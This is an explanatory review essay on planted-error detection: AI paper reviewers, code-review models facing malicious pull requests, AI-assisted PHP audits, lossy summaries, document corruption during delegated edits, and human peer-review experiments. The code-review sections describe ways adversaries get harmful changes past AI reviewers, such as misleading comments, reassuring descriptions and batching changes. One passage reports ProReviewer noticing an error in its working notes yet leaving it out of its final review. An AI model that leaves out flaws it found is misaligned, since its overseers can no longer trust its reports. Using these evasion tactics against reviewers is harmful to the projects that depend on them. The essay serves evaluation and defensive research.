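Most people who want an opinion on a paper ask for a review, which has to cover things like novelty and clarity as well as errors. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) compared this kind of request with a targeted one. They wrote a one-paragraph paper claiming that a new algorithm can find a number in a sorted list of m numbers with only √m comparisons, and that no algorithm can do better. The second claim is false because binary search, which halves the list at every step, needs only about log₂ m comparisons. For a list of a million numbers, binary search needs about 20 comparisons, while the new algorithm needs 1,000.

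When Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 for a review, the review mentioned binary search and its speed, but still called the new result a potentially significant advance and recommended conditional acceptance. When they asked it to check whether the claims were correct, it identified the second claim as false, so it evidently had the necessary information in both cases.

Liu and Shah then used only targeted prompts on 13 other short papers, and GPT-4 found the planted error in 7. For each paper, they collected three responses to each of three prompts and counted a success if any of the nine responses identified the error. Xi and colleagues describe GPT-4 as struggling with these 13 papers when asked for a general review, but Liu and Shah compared general and targeted prompts only on the paper about sorted lists, and one paper is very little evidence for a general rule.

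Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested general reviews on a larger scale. They treated a paper's reasoning as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support findings. They used GPT-4o-mini to make 391 altered versions of 133 AI papers, each with a broken link in this chain. One version changed a score from 0.907 to 0.807, and another widened a claim to beat earlier methods of a certain type to "all existing models". They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as to spelling and layout.

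Twelve automatic reviewers, including GPT-4.1 and several specialized systems, wrote full reviews of the original and altered papers. If they had noticed the broken reasoning, their reviews should have discussed soundness more, made fewer positive comments and given lower scores. Dycke and Gurevych compared the average change in each measure after harmful edits with the change after harmless ones, and found no significant difference for any reviewer.

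The researchers simulated a good reviewer to check that their method could detect one. They paraphrased an existing review and, for the harmful edits, added a comment about the error and lowered the score. For this simulated reviewer, the difference between harmful and harmless edits was 1.7 times the normal variation, averaged over the three measures, while the highest figure for a real reviewer was 0.13.

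However, the simulated reviewer had an advantage because it started from the same review each time. Real reviewers wrote quite different reviews even after a harmless edit, with only 27% to 57% of the points overlapping, depending on the system. With that much variation, a reviewer that mentioned one planted error in five could easily go undetected.

Later results suggest that this is roughly what happened. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 of the altered papers that checks only whether the review lists the planted error as a weakness. Reviews from three existing systems, all running on a large Qwen model, listed the error for 15%, 19% and 21% of the papers, and reviews from the new system, ProReviewer, listed it for 27%. ProReviewer sometimes identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review, so a missing comment is weak evidence that a model failed to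 notice the error.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) contains the best comparison of the two kinds of request. The researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, with up to four errors in each copy. The errors included wrong numbers, broken formulas, misreported citations and contradictions. They compared a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report with a 978-line prompt that explained how to check each kind of content. They also gave both prompts to Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model.

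| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The detailed prompt more than tripled Gemini's recall on astrophysics papers but barely changed GPT-5.5's. A strong model may do much of the checking without instructions, although GPT-5.5 still gained 17 points on the machine learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote 21 programs to check calculations with the detailed prompt and none with the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools in both cases.

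The prompt made the biggest difference for errors that an ordinary review would not cover. On machine learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7's recall for citation errors rose from 13% to 58%, while its recall for general problems such as contradictions rose only from 67% to 69%. Few referees check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, and a model imitating a referee report may not check either.

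The detailed prompt changes the method as well as the goal, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of asking for errors. But the prompt doesn't need to be long. With a shorter version, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues ran the reviewers on unaltered papers and had other models and programs check the reports. On the machine learning papers, the detailed prompt reduced the number of clearly false reports from GPT-5.5 from 12 to 9. But its total number of reports fell more sharply, from 131 to 69, because the model made fewer general criticisms, which are seldom wrong. The share of reports that were clearly false therefore rose from about 9% to 13%.

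### Minor details, small changes and missing text

A general review concentrates on a paper's main subject and can miss errors elsewhere. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) mapped 257 papers as networks of claims, evidence and methods, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claim. Their system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4, wrote four ordinary reviews of each altered paper. When a contradiction affected the main claim, at least one of the four reviews mentioned it in more than 70% of cases. The share was lower for contradictions further from the main claim.

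Those priorities make sense for a referee, but a wrong dose in the methods section of a medical paper could hurt a patient even if it is far from the main claim.

The system did much worse on real errors. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in only 26% of cases. Most of these papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, which may be harder to review than machine learning. The planted contradictions may also have been unusually easy to notice, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

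Small changes to formulas are hard to find even when the reviewer is looking for errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system, which has GPT-5.5 check a paper one passage at a time, found 71.6% of the errors overall. It caught 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the local changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a different index. With a single prompt for the whole paper, GPT-5.5 caught 46% of the formula changes, so checking by passage hardly helped with them.

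Some of these changes may not be real errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, and changed numbers were among the most doubtful types. Still, it makes sense that a flipped sign is harder to catch than a false claim, because a claim often conflicts with several parts of a paper, while a sign may conflict only with the result of a derivation that the reviewer would have to redo.

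Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first version was too easy for the models, and making it harder required deleting text as well as altering it. In the final version, GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results they liked. Many honest papers lack such a statement, so a reviewer has little reason to suspect that someone deleted it.

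GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it found. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

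## Small harmful changes in code

Programmers usually change shared software through pull requests. Ordinary software compares the proposed code with the current version and gives the reviewer a diff, which lists every added and deleted line. Models did badly at finding dropped lines in AbsenceBench's pull requests, but a diff marks every deletion, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the changes are safe.

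By August 2026, programmers were merging almost 130 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the largest site for shared code, according to figures cited in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Automated reviewers increasingly influence which of these changes get human attention.

### What the reviewer sees

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a cycle. A programmer submits a change, and someone decides how urgently it needs review. The reviewer gathers background, such as related problem reports, then checks whether the change is correct and whether it creates new risks. The programmer revises the code in response to the reviewer's comments, automated tests usually run, and the cycle repeats until the change is accepted.

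How much a reviewing model sees depends on the product. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, explain that GitHub Copilot works mainly from the diff, along with the title, description and commit messages. Claude Code can also search the project's other files, read its history and look things up on the web. Some projects let it approve or reject changes by itself. The contributor writes the title and description, so a careful reviewer has to treat them as claims to check.

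A dangerous change can look fine in the diff, because the danger may come from code that stayed the same. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a pull request added a way to resume a paused run of an AI agent. The new code took the run's identifier from the user and checked that the user had access to the project named in the web address. But the existing code that looked up the run never checked that the run belonged to that project. Anyone with the identifier of another customer's run could resume it, read the saved conversation, and approve actions that were waiting for a human decision. To catch this, a reviewer has to open a file that the pull request doesn't change and notice the missing check.

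Few tests separately measure the ability to understand a code change, which includes working out what else the change affects. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 16 of the 60 older datasets treat this as its own task. Only one of the 31 datasets from the era of language models does, although others test it indirectly.

### Rejecting a change without naming the flaw

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called MALPR-Bench, with 89 harmful pull requests and 50 harmless ones from 44 code bases. They call the harmful ones malicious, though nobody wrote them to get past a reviewer. Many are real security fixes that were either incomplete to begin with or partly undone by the researchers. Another 12 contain flaws that the researchers' own reviewer, PRGuard, found in widely used software. The harmless pull requests contain complete fixes.

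The researchers recorded whether a reviewer blocked each pull request and whether it named the actual flaw. To count as naming the flaw, the reviewer had to describe the affected behavior, the missing or broken safeguard, and the consequence. They ran CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer with more than 300,000 installations, on 31 of the harmful pull requests and compared it with a version of PRGuard that uses a DeepSeek model.

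| Type of flaw | Pull requests | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code or a deleted check | 17 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A required check that nobody added | 14 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

A third of CodeRabbit's blocks were for the wrong reason. For example, it blocked the pull request about paused runs, but the problem it reported was how the program displayed secrets on the user's screen. A programmer could fix that and resubmit the change with the dangerous part intact. A block for the wrong reason is still better than an approval, because it might make someone look more closely.

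PRGuard's lead comes entirely from the 12 flaws that another version of PRGuard had discovered, which gave it an advantage. Nine of those flaws involve a missing check. On the other 19 pull requests, each reviewer named 12 flaws. CodeRabbit blocked 14 of those 19, so its problem with wrong reasons was also much smaller there. The gap between blocking and naming therefore depends heavily on which flaws a test includes.

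Missing checks were hard for PRGuard too. The researchers ran it with GPT-5.5 as well as the DeepSeek model, and both versions named the flaw in all 37 pull requests that removed existing protection, where the diff showed the removal. In seven others, a security fix left out a safeguard it needed, so the diff had no changed line to mark the omission, and both versions named only three of those flaws. Naming a flaw also didn't guarantee a block, because the GPT-5.5 version blocked only 26 of the 37 pull requests that removed protection.

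CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 flaws whose evidence was in the files the pull request changed, but none of the seven that required evidence from other files. More context can help. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 only the diff for 12 pull requests with missing checks, it blocked one, for the wrong reason. With the related code that PRGuard collects, it blocked six. Context also helped GPT-5.5 support its conclusions. On the 19 pull requests that PRGuard hadn't discovered, it named 13 flaws from the diff alone but supported only six with the right evidence. With the full system, it named 14 and supported 12.

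However, access to the whole code base wasn't enough. Chen and colleagues let OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, search freely and gave it two attempts at each of seven harmful pull requests. Codex identified three of the four flaws that had evidence in the changed files. For the other three flaws, the evidence was in code that did a similar job but had no direct connection to the change. Codex identified none of these, although it blocked the pull request in four of six attempts. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the task resembles finding an inconsistency in a long report, where a reviewer can read everything and still not compare the two passages that conflict.

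On the 50 harmless pull requests, PRGuard raised five false alarms with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. That rate would be high for a busy project, but all of these pull requests change security code, and ordinary changes might cause fewer false alarms.

### When the problem looks familiar

A model can also overlook a change in text in its prompt if it recognizes the rest. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested this on six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews.

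In one condition, researchers changed a word critical to the problem's meaning, such as "max" to "min", but kept the name of the function the model had to write, which often gives away the original problem. They then ran the model's code on the original tests. If the code passed, the model had probably solved the original problem, and if it failed, they counted the model as having adapted to the change.

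Models adapted in 54% of cases. When the researchers replaced the function name with a neutral word, the share rose to about 66%. The three models with extended reasoning, which were tested only with the neutral name, were no better than the others at noticing changed words.

The 54% probably overstates how often models react to a single changed word. The researchers changed each problem up to ten times, and more code failed the original tests as the changes accumulated. Some code would have failed anyway, since the models also failed on 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. But not every altered problem needs a different solution, so models that seemed to ignore a change may sometimes have been right.

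One problem is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". Ismailov and Asanova replaced "characters" with a series of technical terms, including "phonemes", the sounds that distinguish words in speech. All six models kept splitting the text at the spaces, as the original problem requires. In a later version with "morphemes", the smallest units of meaning, one model wrote "characters (morphemes)" in its reasoning but still solved the original problem. It had evidently processed the new word but didn't treat it as a new requirement. A person might have done the same, because "non-space phonemes" doesn't make much sense.

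A model that has seen a problem many times in training can reproduce the standard solution from a few cues. If one word of the problem is changed, the function name and most of the sentences still point to the original. Ignoring an odd word is often sensible, because in a familiar text it is usually a mistake. Relying on these cues let models solve most of the problems even after the researchers had deleted much of the text, but it fails when someone has changed a word on purpose.

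A reviewer could make the same mistake with code. If a function looks like a well-known sorting routine with one comparison reversed, the reviewer may judge the routine it remembers. This experiment is only indirect evidence of that, because the models were writing code and had not been asked to look for changes. In a pull request, the diff would also highlight the reversed comparison if the function already existed. If the whole function were new, the diff would be less helpful because it would mark every line as added.

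### Comments that say the code is safe

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether misleading comments make models overlook security flaws. Comments are notes for programmers that have no effect when the program runs. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one security flaw. They reviewed each program once without comments and once with comments that falsely presented the code as safe.

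| Model | Flaws detected, no comments | Flaws detected, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With the comments, the models missed 48 flaws they had caught without them, but caught 53 they had missed. These changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. The test could have failed to detect a drop of a few points in a single model, such as Sonar Pro's, but the results for all eight models together show no sign of a general effect.

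Thornton suggests that models resist misleading comments partly because they can check them against the code. This is easy when the program has 15 to 60 lines and the flaw is visible. It would be harder if a comment described a safeguard in another file. Every model also saw the same comments, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone tailored them to a particular reviewer.

The high detection rates are weak evidence of how well models find flaws in larger programs, and Thornton didn't measure false alarms. A response counted as a success if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a model could get credit by listing many possible problems.

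Some flaws were hard to find with or without comments in the code. One program checks whether an action is allowed and then performs it, but the situation can change between the two steps. Three of the five commercial models missed this flaw. Four missed a flaw in a login check that leaks information through the time it takes to run. The program's output would not reveal that flaw, since the check still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones.

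Thornton also tried several defenses against misleading comments. The best was to add the findings of static analysis tools to the prompt. These tools search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. With their findings, four of the commercial models detected 96.9% of the flaws on average, compared with 92% to 94% without them.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. One defense recovered none of the missed flaws but still had a detection rate of 95.1%, so the tests of the defenses seem to have included a larger share of easy programs. Thornton had also confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the benchmark, so a reviewer given its findings probably already had most of the answers. In MALPR-Bench, by contrast, Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on the 21 shared cases to which it applied. It identified none of the flaws, so its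 findings would not have helped a reviewer.

Mitropoulos and colleagues found that reassuring descriptions can lower detection of harmful changes, at least in older models. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) report in *PRWeaver* that detection fell from 50–60% to 16–22% when reviewers considered many changes together instead of one at a time.

### The flaws in PHP

Models have also helped find serious flaws that people had missed for years. On October 21, 2026, the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. The flaws had been there for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

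*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) credits AI with finding the flaws first, but according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024 while fixing a different problem. Nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, and work on a fix stalled. Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had Anthropic's Claude Mythos scan PHP, but its account doesn't mention whether the scan flagged this flaw.

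Researchers at the security firm Calif began an audit using AI on July 30. On August 11 the firm reported a way to run code on a server through this flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The AI-assisted audits showed how dangerous the suspected weakness was, which people had not established in two years of attention to it.

*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same path for attackers a month after the emergency fixes. More than two months of intensive work on the problem had not ruled out further similar flaws.

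### Finding some flaws and catching a particular one

An audit like Calif's succeeds if it finds any serious flaw, but a reviewer of a pull request has to catch the flaw in that pull request, if there is one. Suppose a code base has 50 flaws, and an audit has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The audit will find at least one flaw 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but if someone added one of the 50 on purpose, the chance of finding that one is still 5%.

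Nobody knows how many flaws remain in PHP, so we can't tell from the discoveries what share of its flaws models can find. A machine-checked proof can sometimes show that a code base is free of a certain kind of flaw, but discovering flaws can't, no matter how many are found.

Audits also leave more time to sort real flaws from false alarms. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Not all of the reports came from models, and some of the duplicates described real flaws. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), someone on the team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before deciding whether it is valid. If an audit finds nothing, another team can try again a month later with a better model. But once a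 reviewer approves a harmful pull request, the change may be in use before anyone looks at it again.

Calif spent 12 days on its audit before it reported the flaw, while PRGuard's typical review took between one and three minutes. A reviewer has far less code to search in a pull request. A model that can help find a decade-old flaw in PHP would therefore probably catch many harmful pull requests if it had days to examine each one, but few projects could wait that long for every change.

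The PHP flaws were also accidents, not adversarial edits that someone had chosen to get past a language model.

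## Summaries and repeated editing

Programmers can run tests and read a diff, but someone reading a contract or report often has neither. If the document is too long to read, many people rely on a model's summary.

A summary can expose a changed detail only if it mentions that detail. Even then, it will usually repeat the altered version without comment, so the reader has to know what the document should have said to notice the change.

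Suppose a report contains 2,000 statements and its summary includes 40 of them. If someone alters a randomly chosen statement, there is a 2% chance that it appears in the summary.

Important statements are more likely to appear in a summary, though. Suppose 100 of the statements are important and supply 30 of the 40 in the summary. An altered statement then has a 30% chance of appearing if it is important, and about a 0.5% chance (10 in 1,900) if it is not. An adversarial edit is more likely than a random one to affect an important statement. But if only one reader in five would recognize the altered version as wrong, someone reading the summary has just a 6% chance of noticing an edit to an important statement. An adversary who expects people to read only the summary also has a reason to alter details that summaries leave out.

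A summary can also cover the right subject but omit the detail that changed. "The contract caps the supplier's liability" is accurate whether the cap is $1 million or $10 million.

If a document gives a figure twice and someone alters only one instance, a summary may use the unaltered figure and wrongly reassure the reader. This could happen fairly often in clinical notes, where Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they looked for appeared in more than one place.

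### What summaries leave out

Hospital records show how much detail a summary drops. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, compared the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, about 580 sentences per stay, with the summaries that clinicians wrote at discharge. GPT-5 mini labeled each sentence by how the summary reflected it:

- For 5.9% of the sentences, or about 34 per stay, the summary stated the same fact.
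- Another 30.5% supported something in the summary but added a value, a time or a method that the summary left out.
- The other 63.5% supported nothing in the summary.

If someone altered a dose or a date in a random sentence, the summary would show the change only about 6% of the time, even though it mentioned the subject of more than a third of the sentences. These figures are rough because the model's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians.

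Summaries written by models can also leave out relevant information. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays. They had trained a program on older summaries to identify the sentences clinicians tend to include, and they used it to list ten such sentences missing from each new summary. Two clinicians independently reviewed the 250 sentences. At least one of them judged 141 to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. All but one summary had at least one omission that both confirmed. The clinicians may have been too quick to agree with the program, since the researchers included no decoys and showed them a model's explanation of each sentence's context.

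The clinicians' disagreements suggest that importance depends a lot on who is judging. Models disagree too. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the grades agreed barely more than they would by chance (kappa 0.18). A written rubric raised agreement to 0.66, though with a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A reader who asks for "the important points" therefore can't predict very well which details the summary will include.

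Some evaluations have found far fewer omissions. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Kahl and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements in 147 AI summaries of patient charts. That is about one omission for every three summaries, compared with more than five in each of Gemini's. The summaries may have differed in quality, but Lin and colleagues' program also pointed the clinicians to specific sentences to judge, which probably contributed to the difference.

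Summaries can also distort what they include. Fox and colleagues report on three commercial products that write clinical notes from consultations. The products wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, and 31% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure. The most common type of failure was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations.

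Qualifications are also easy to lose, including when people write the notes. In one clinician's note, a doctor's remark that the patient probably had "a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A contract summary could similarly turn a conditional duty into an unconditional one, and a reader of the summary couldn't notice that someone had altered the condition. But these studies are all medical, so they don't show how often this happens with contracts or financial reports.

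### Checking a summary against its source

The reverse task is to find a small error in a summary with the source at hand. This should be easier than reviewing the source, because a summary makes few statements and each one can be looked up. *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. GPT-3.5 made small changes to summaries that annotators had confirmed were accurate, inserting and deleting between three and four words on average. The annotators then decided whether each change had introduced a factual error. One news summary originally said that European Commission staff had to delete TikTok from their work devices, and the edited version said they were not required to.

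The benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries of ten kinds of text, mostly under 2,000 words long. A model gets the source and one edited summary, and says whether they are consistent. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accurate summaries that the model accepts and the share of inaccurate ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 was the best model of the time:

| Source | GPT-4 | GPT-4, also given the original summary | People |
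|---|---|---|---|
| US bills | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Earnings calls | 88.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| All ten kinds of text | 82.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

The people had an advantage because they had to check the original summary before judging the edited versions. The middle column is therefore the fairer comparison, and there GPT-4 was only 2 points behind. Having the original summary as a reference helped GPT-4 most with the bills, where it had done worst.

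GPT-4 scored 92.7% on errors made by inserting a word like "not" but about 82% on swapped names and antonyms. Across all the systems tested, average accuracy rose from 59% when a summary had one type of edit to 74% when it had four. A summary with a single adversarial edit would be closer to the 59% case.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would almost certainly score higher. The closest recent evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, whose GPT-based reviewers usually scored a note lower than the intact version when a statement had been added or altered. Two of the reviewers did even better with a Gemini model, ranking the intact version higher about 95% and 96% of the time. But ranking two versions is easier than judging one, and the Gemini model also had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

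Access to the source matters a great deal for catching errors. Fox and colleagues also tested their best GPT-based reviewer on 300 clinical texts without a source. Physicians had labeled an error in about half of them. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer caught 51% of the errors. People who keep a summary and discard the source lose most of the evidence that could expose an error.

### Errors that models introduce while editing

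Models also introduce harmful changes by accident when they edit documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The difficulty is that an edited document is supposed to differ from the original, so a simple comparison can't separate damage from the requested changes. Laban and colleagues solved this with edits that can be undone:

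1. The model gets a real document and an instruction. For example, it has to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model gets the result and the reverse instruction, which is to merge the files back into one ledger in order of date.
3. A program compares the returned document with the original. If the model did everything right, they have the same content.
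4. The returned document goes through another pair of edits, up to ten pairs, or 20 interactions in total.

Each domain has its own scoring program that compares content and ignores differences in presentation. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

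The documents were about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or roughly five to nine pages. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need. The scores below are averages across all domains. A severe failure is a pair of edits that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
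| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models damaged an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the only domain where most models finished with a score of at least 98%.

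Severe failures caused 81% to 86% of the damage done by the three best models, while many other edits left the document nearly intact. This makes spot checks unreliable. Only 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a severe failure in the first pair of edits, but 55% had one by the end, so someone who found the early edits sound would have learned little about the later ones.

The remaining losses came in smaller steps, which added up to about 3 points per run for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.4. Even a severe failure can come from changing a single digit, as when 200 grams of butter becomes 800. Models therefore make small harmful edits during ordinary work, without an adversary. A wrong figure in a document that a model has edited is weak evidence of tampering, and someone who altered the figure on purpose could blame the model.

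Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from wrong content by counting items such as ledger entries. If a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 95 and a score of 80%, they attribute 5 points of the loss to deletion and 15 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wrong amounts are harder to notice than many missing entries because they don't make the document visibly shorter.

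Longer documents degraded more. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, documents of 1,000 tokens scored 91.4% after 20 interactions, compared with 59.9% for those of 10,000 tokens. Even the larger documents are short compared with the bond disclosures in FIND. GPT-5.4 also preserved more content when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times (about 87%) than when the tasks varied (67%).

### Can a model find the damage afterwards?

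Laban and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as an alternative to their scoring programs. They gave it the original and the returned document and had it rate from 0 to 100 how well the meaning was preserved. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. The models used as judges tended to give high ratings to damaged documents that looked like the originals.

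Some of this disagreement may come from the programs' own choices, such as how much a recipe's tips should count. GPT-5.4 also gave only a single rating, and having to list differences might have made it more careful. But it had a reference copy that the document should have matched exactly. In ordinary use, a reviewer has only the version from before the edit, and if the task was to convert a ledger to euros, every amount will differ from that version.

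### Replies and newer models

In DELEGATE-52, access to tools lowered the final scores of the four models tested by an average of 6 points, and GPT-5.4's by 3, even though a program can change one line and leave the rest alone. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading and rewriting whole files through a tool is the same round trip with an extra step. That is a fair criticism of how the models often worked, but they could also run code, and GPT-5.4 did so in about half of its tasks. The tasks also required judgment about the text, so a short program could not have completed them alone.

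Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026, calls the benchmark a stress test and the tool setup simplified. It says commercial systems can reduce the damage with domain-specific tools and checks between steps, but gives no scores for such systems.

The newest OpenAI model that Laban and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, scored 71.5%, up from 14.7% for the version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier. Given this improvement, current models such as GPT-6 Astra probably preserve much more.

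Another approach is to restrict what the model can change. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a system that specifies before each edit which parts of a document the model may alter and what must stay the same. The model cannot widen those limits while it works. This could block stray changes even if no one notices them, though it would let some through if the limits were too broad and block harmless edits if they were too narrow. A wrong figure could still get through in the passage the model was supposed to change.

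## Human reviewers and the analogy with change blindness

People, like models, miss many planted edits. Some of the best evidence comes from medical journals that tested their own peer reviewers. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial about the early results, reports that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

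Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, put ten major errors in a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment and gave it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About two thirds of the reviewers did not realize that the results didn't support the conclusions. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers that had nine major errors each. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

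| Experiment | Reviews | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 | 29% to 33% |

GPT-5.5 found more than 60% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers, even when the prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report. This doesn't show that it is better than human referees, who were tested on different papers with different errors. Human referees also don't have to list everything they notice, and one who has found three fatal flaws already has enough to reject the paper.

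In the experiment by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors. Over 60% of them noticed that the randomization was biased, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. But a referee has nine chances to find a reason to reject a paper with nine major errors, and may have only one when the paper contains an adversarial edit.

Schroter and colleagues trained some reviewers with a face-to-face course or a self-study package, and both had only small effects. In a later review of ten studies, Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

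### Searching for discrepancies on purpose

Referees have many things to assess besides errors. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, set a task much closer to the one in FIND. They asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart study. The paper contained 39, none of them planted.

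In one table, 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition. Each patient is 0.5% of the group, so the share could have been 18.0% or 18.5% but not 18.1%. Another table gave the change in a measurement as −29.3, although the measurement went from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7.

The readers found an average of 4.7% of the discrepancies, or fewer than two each, and 62% of the readers found none. The scoring was generous, because a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all the others of that type there.

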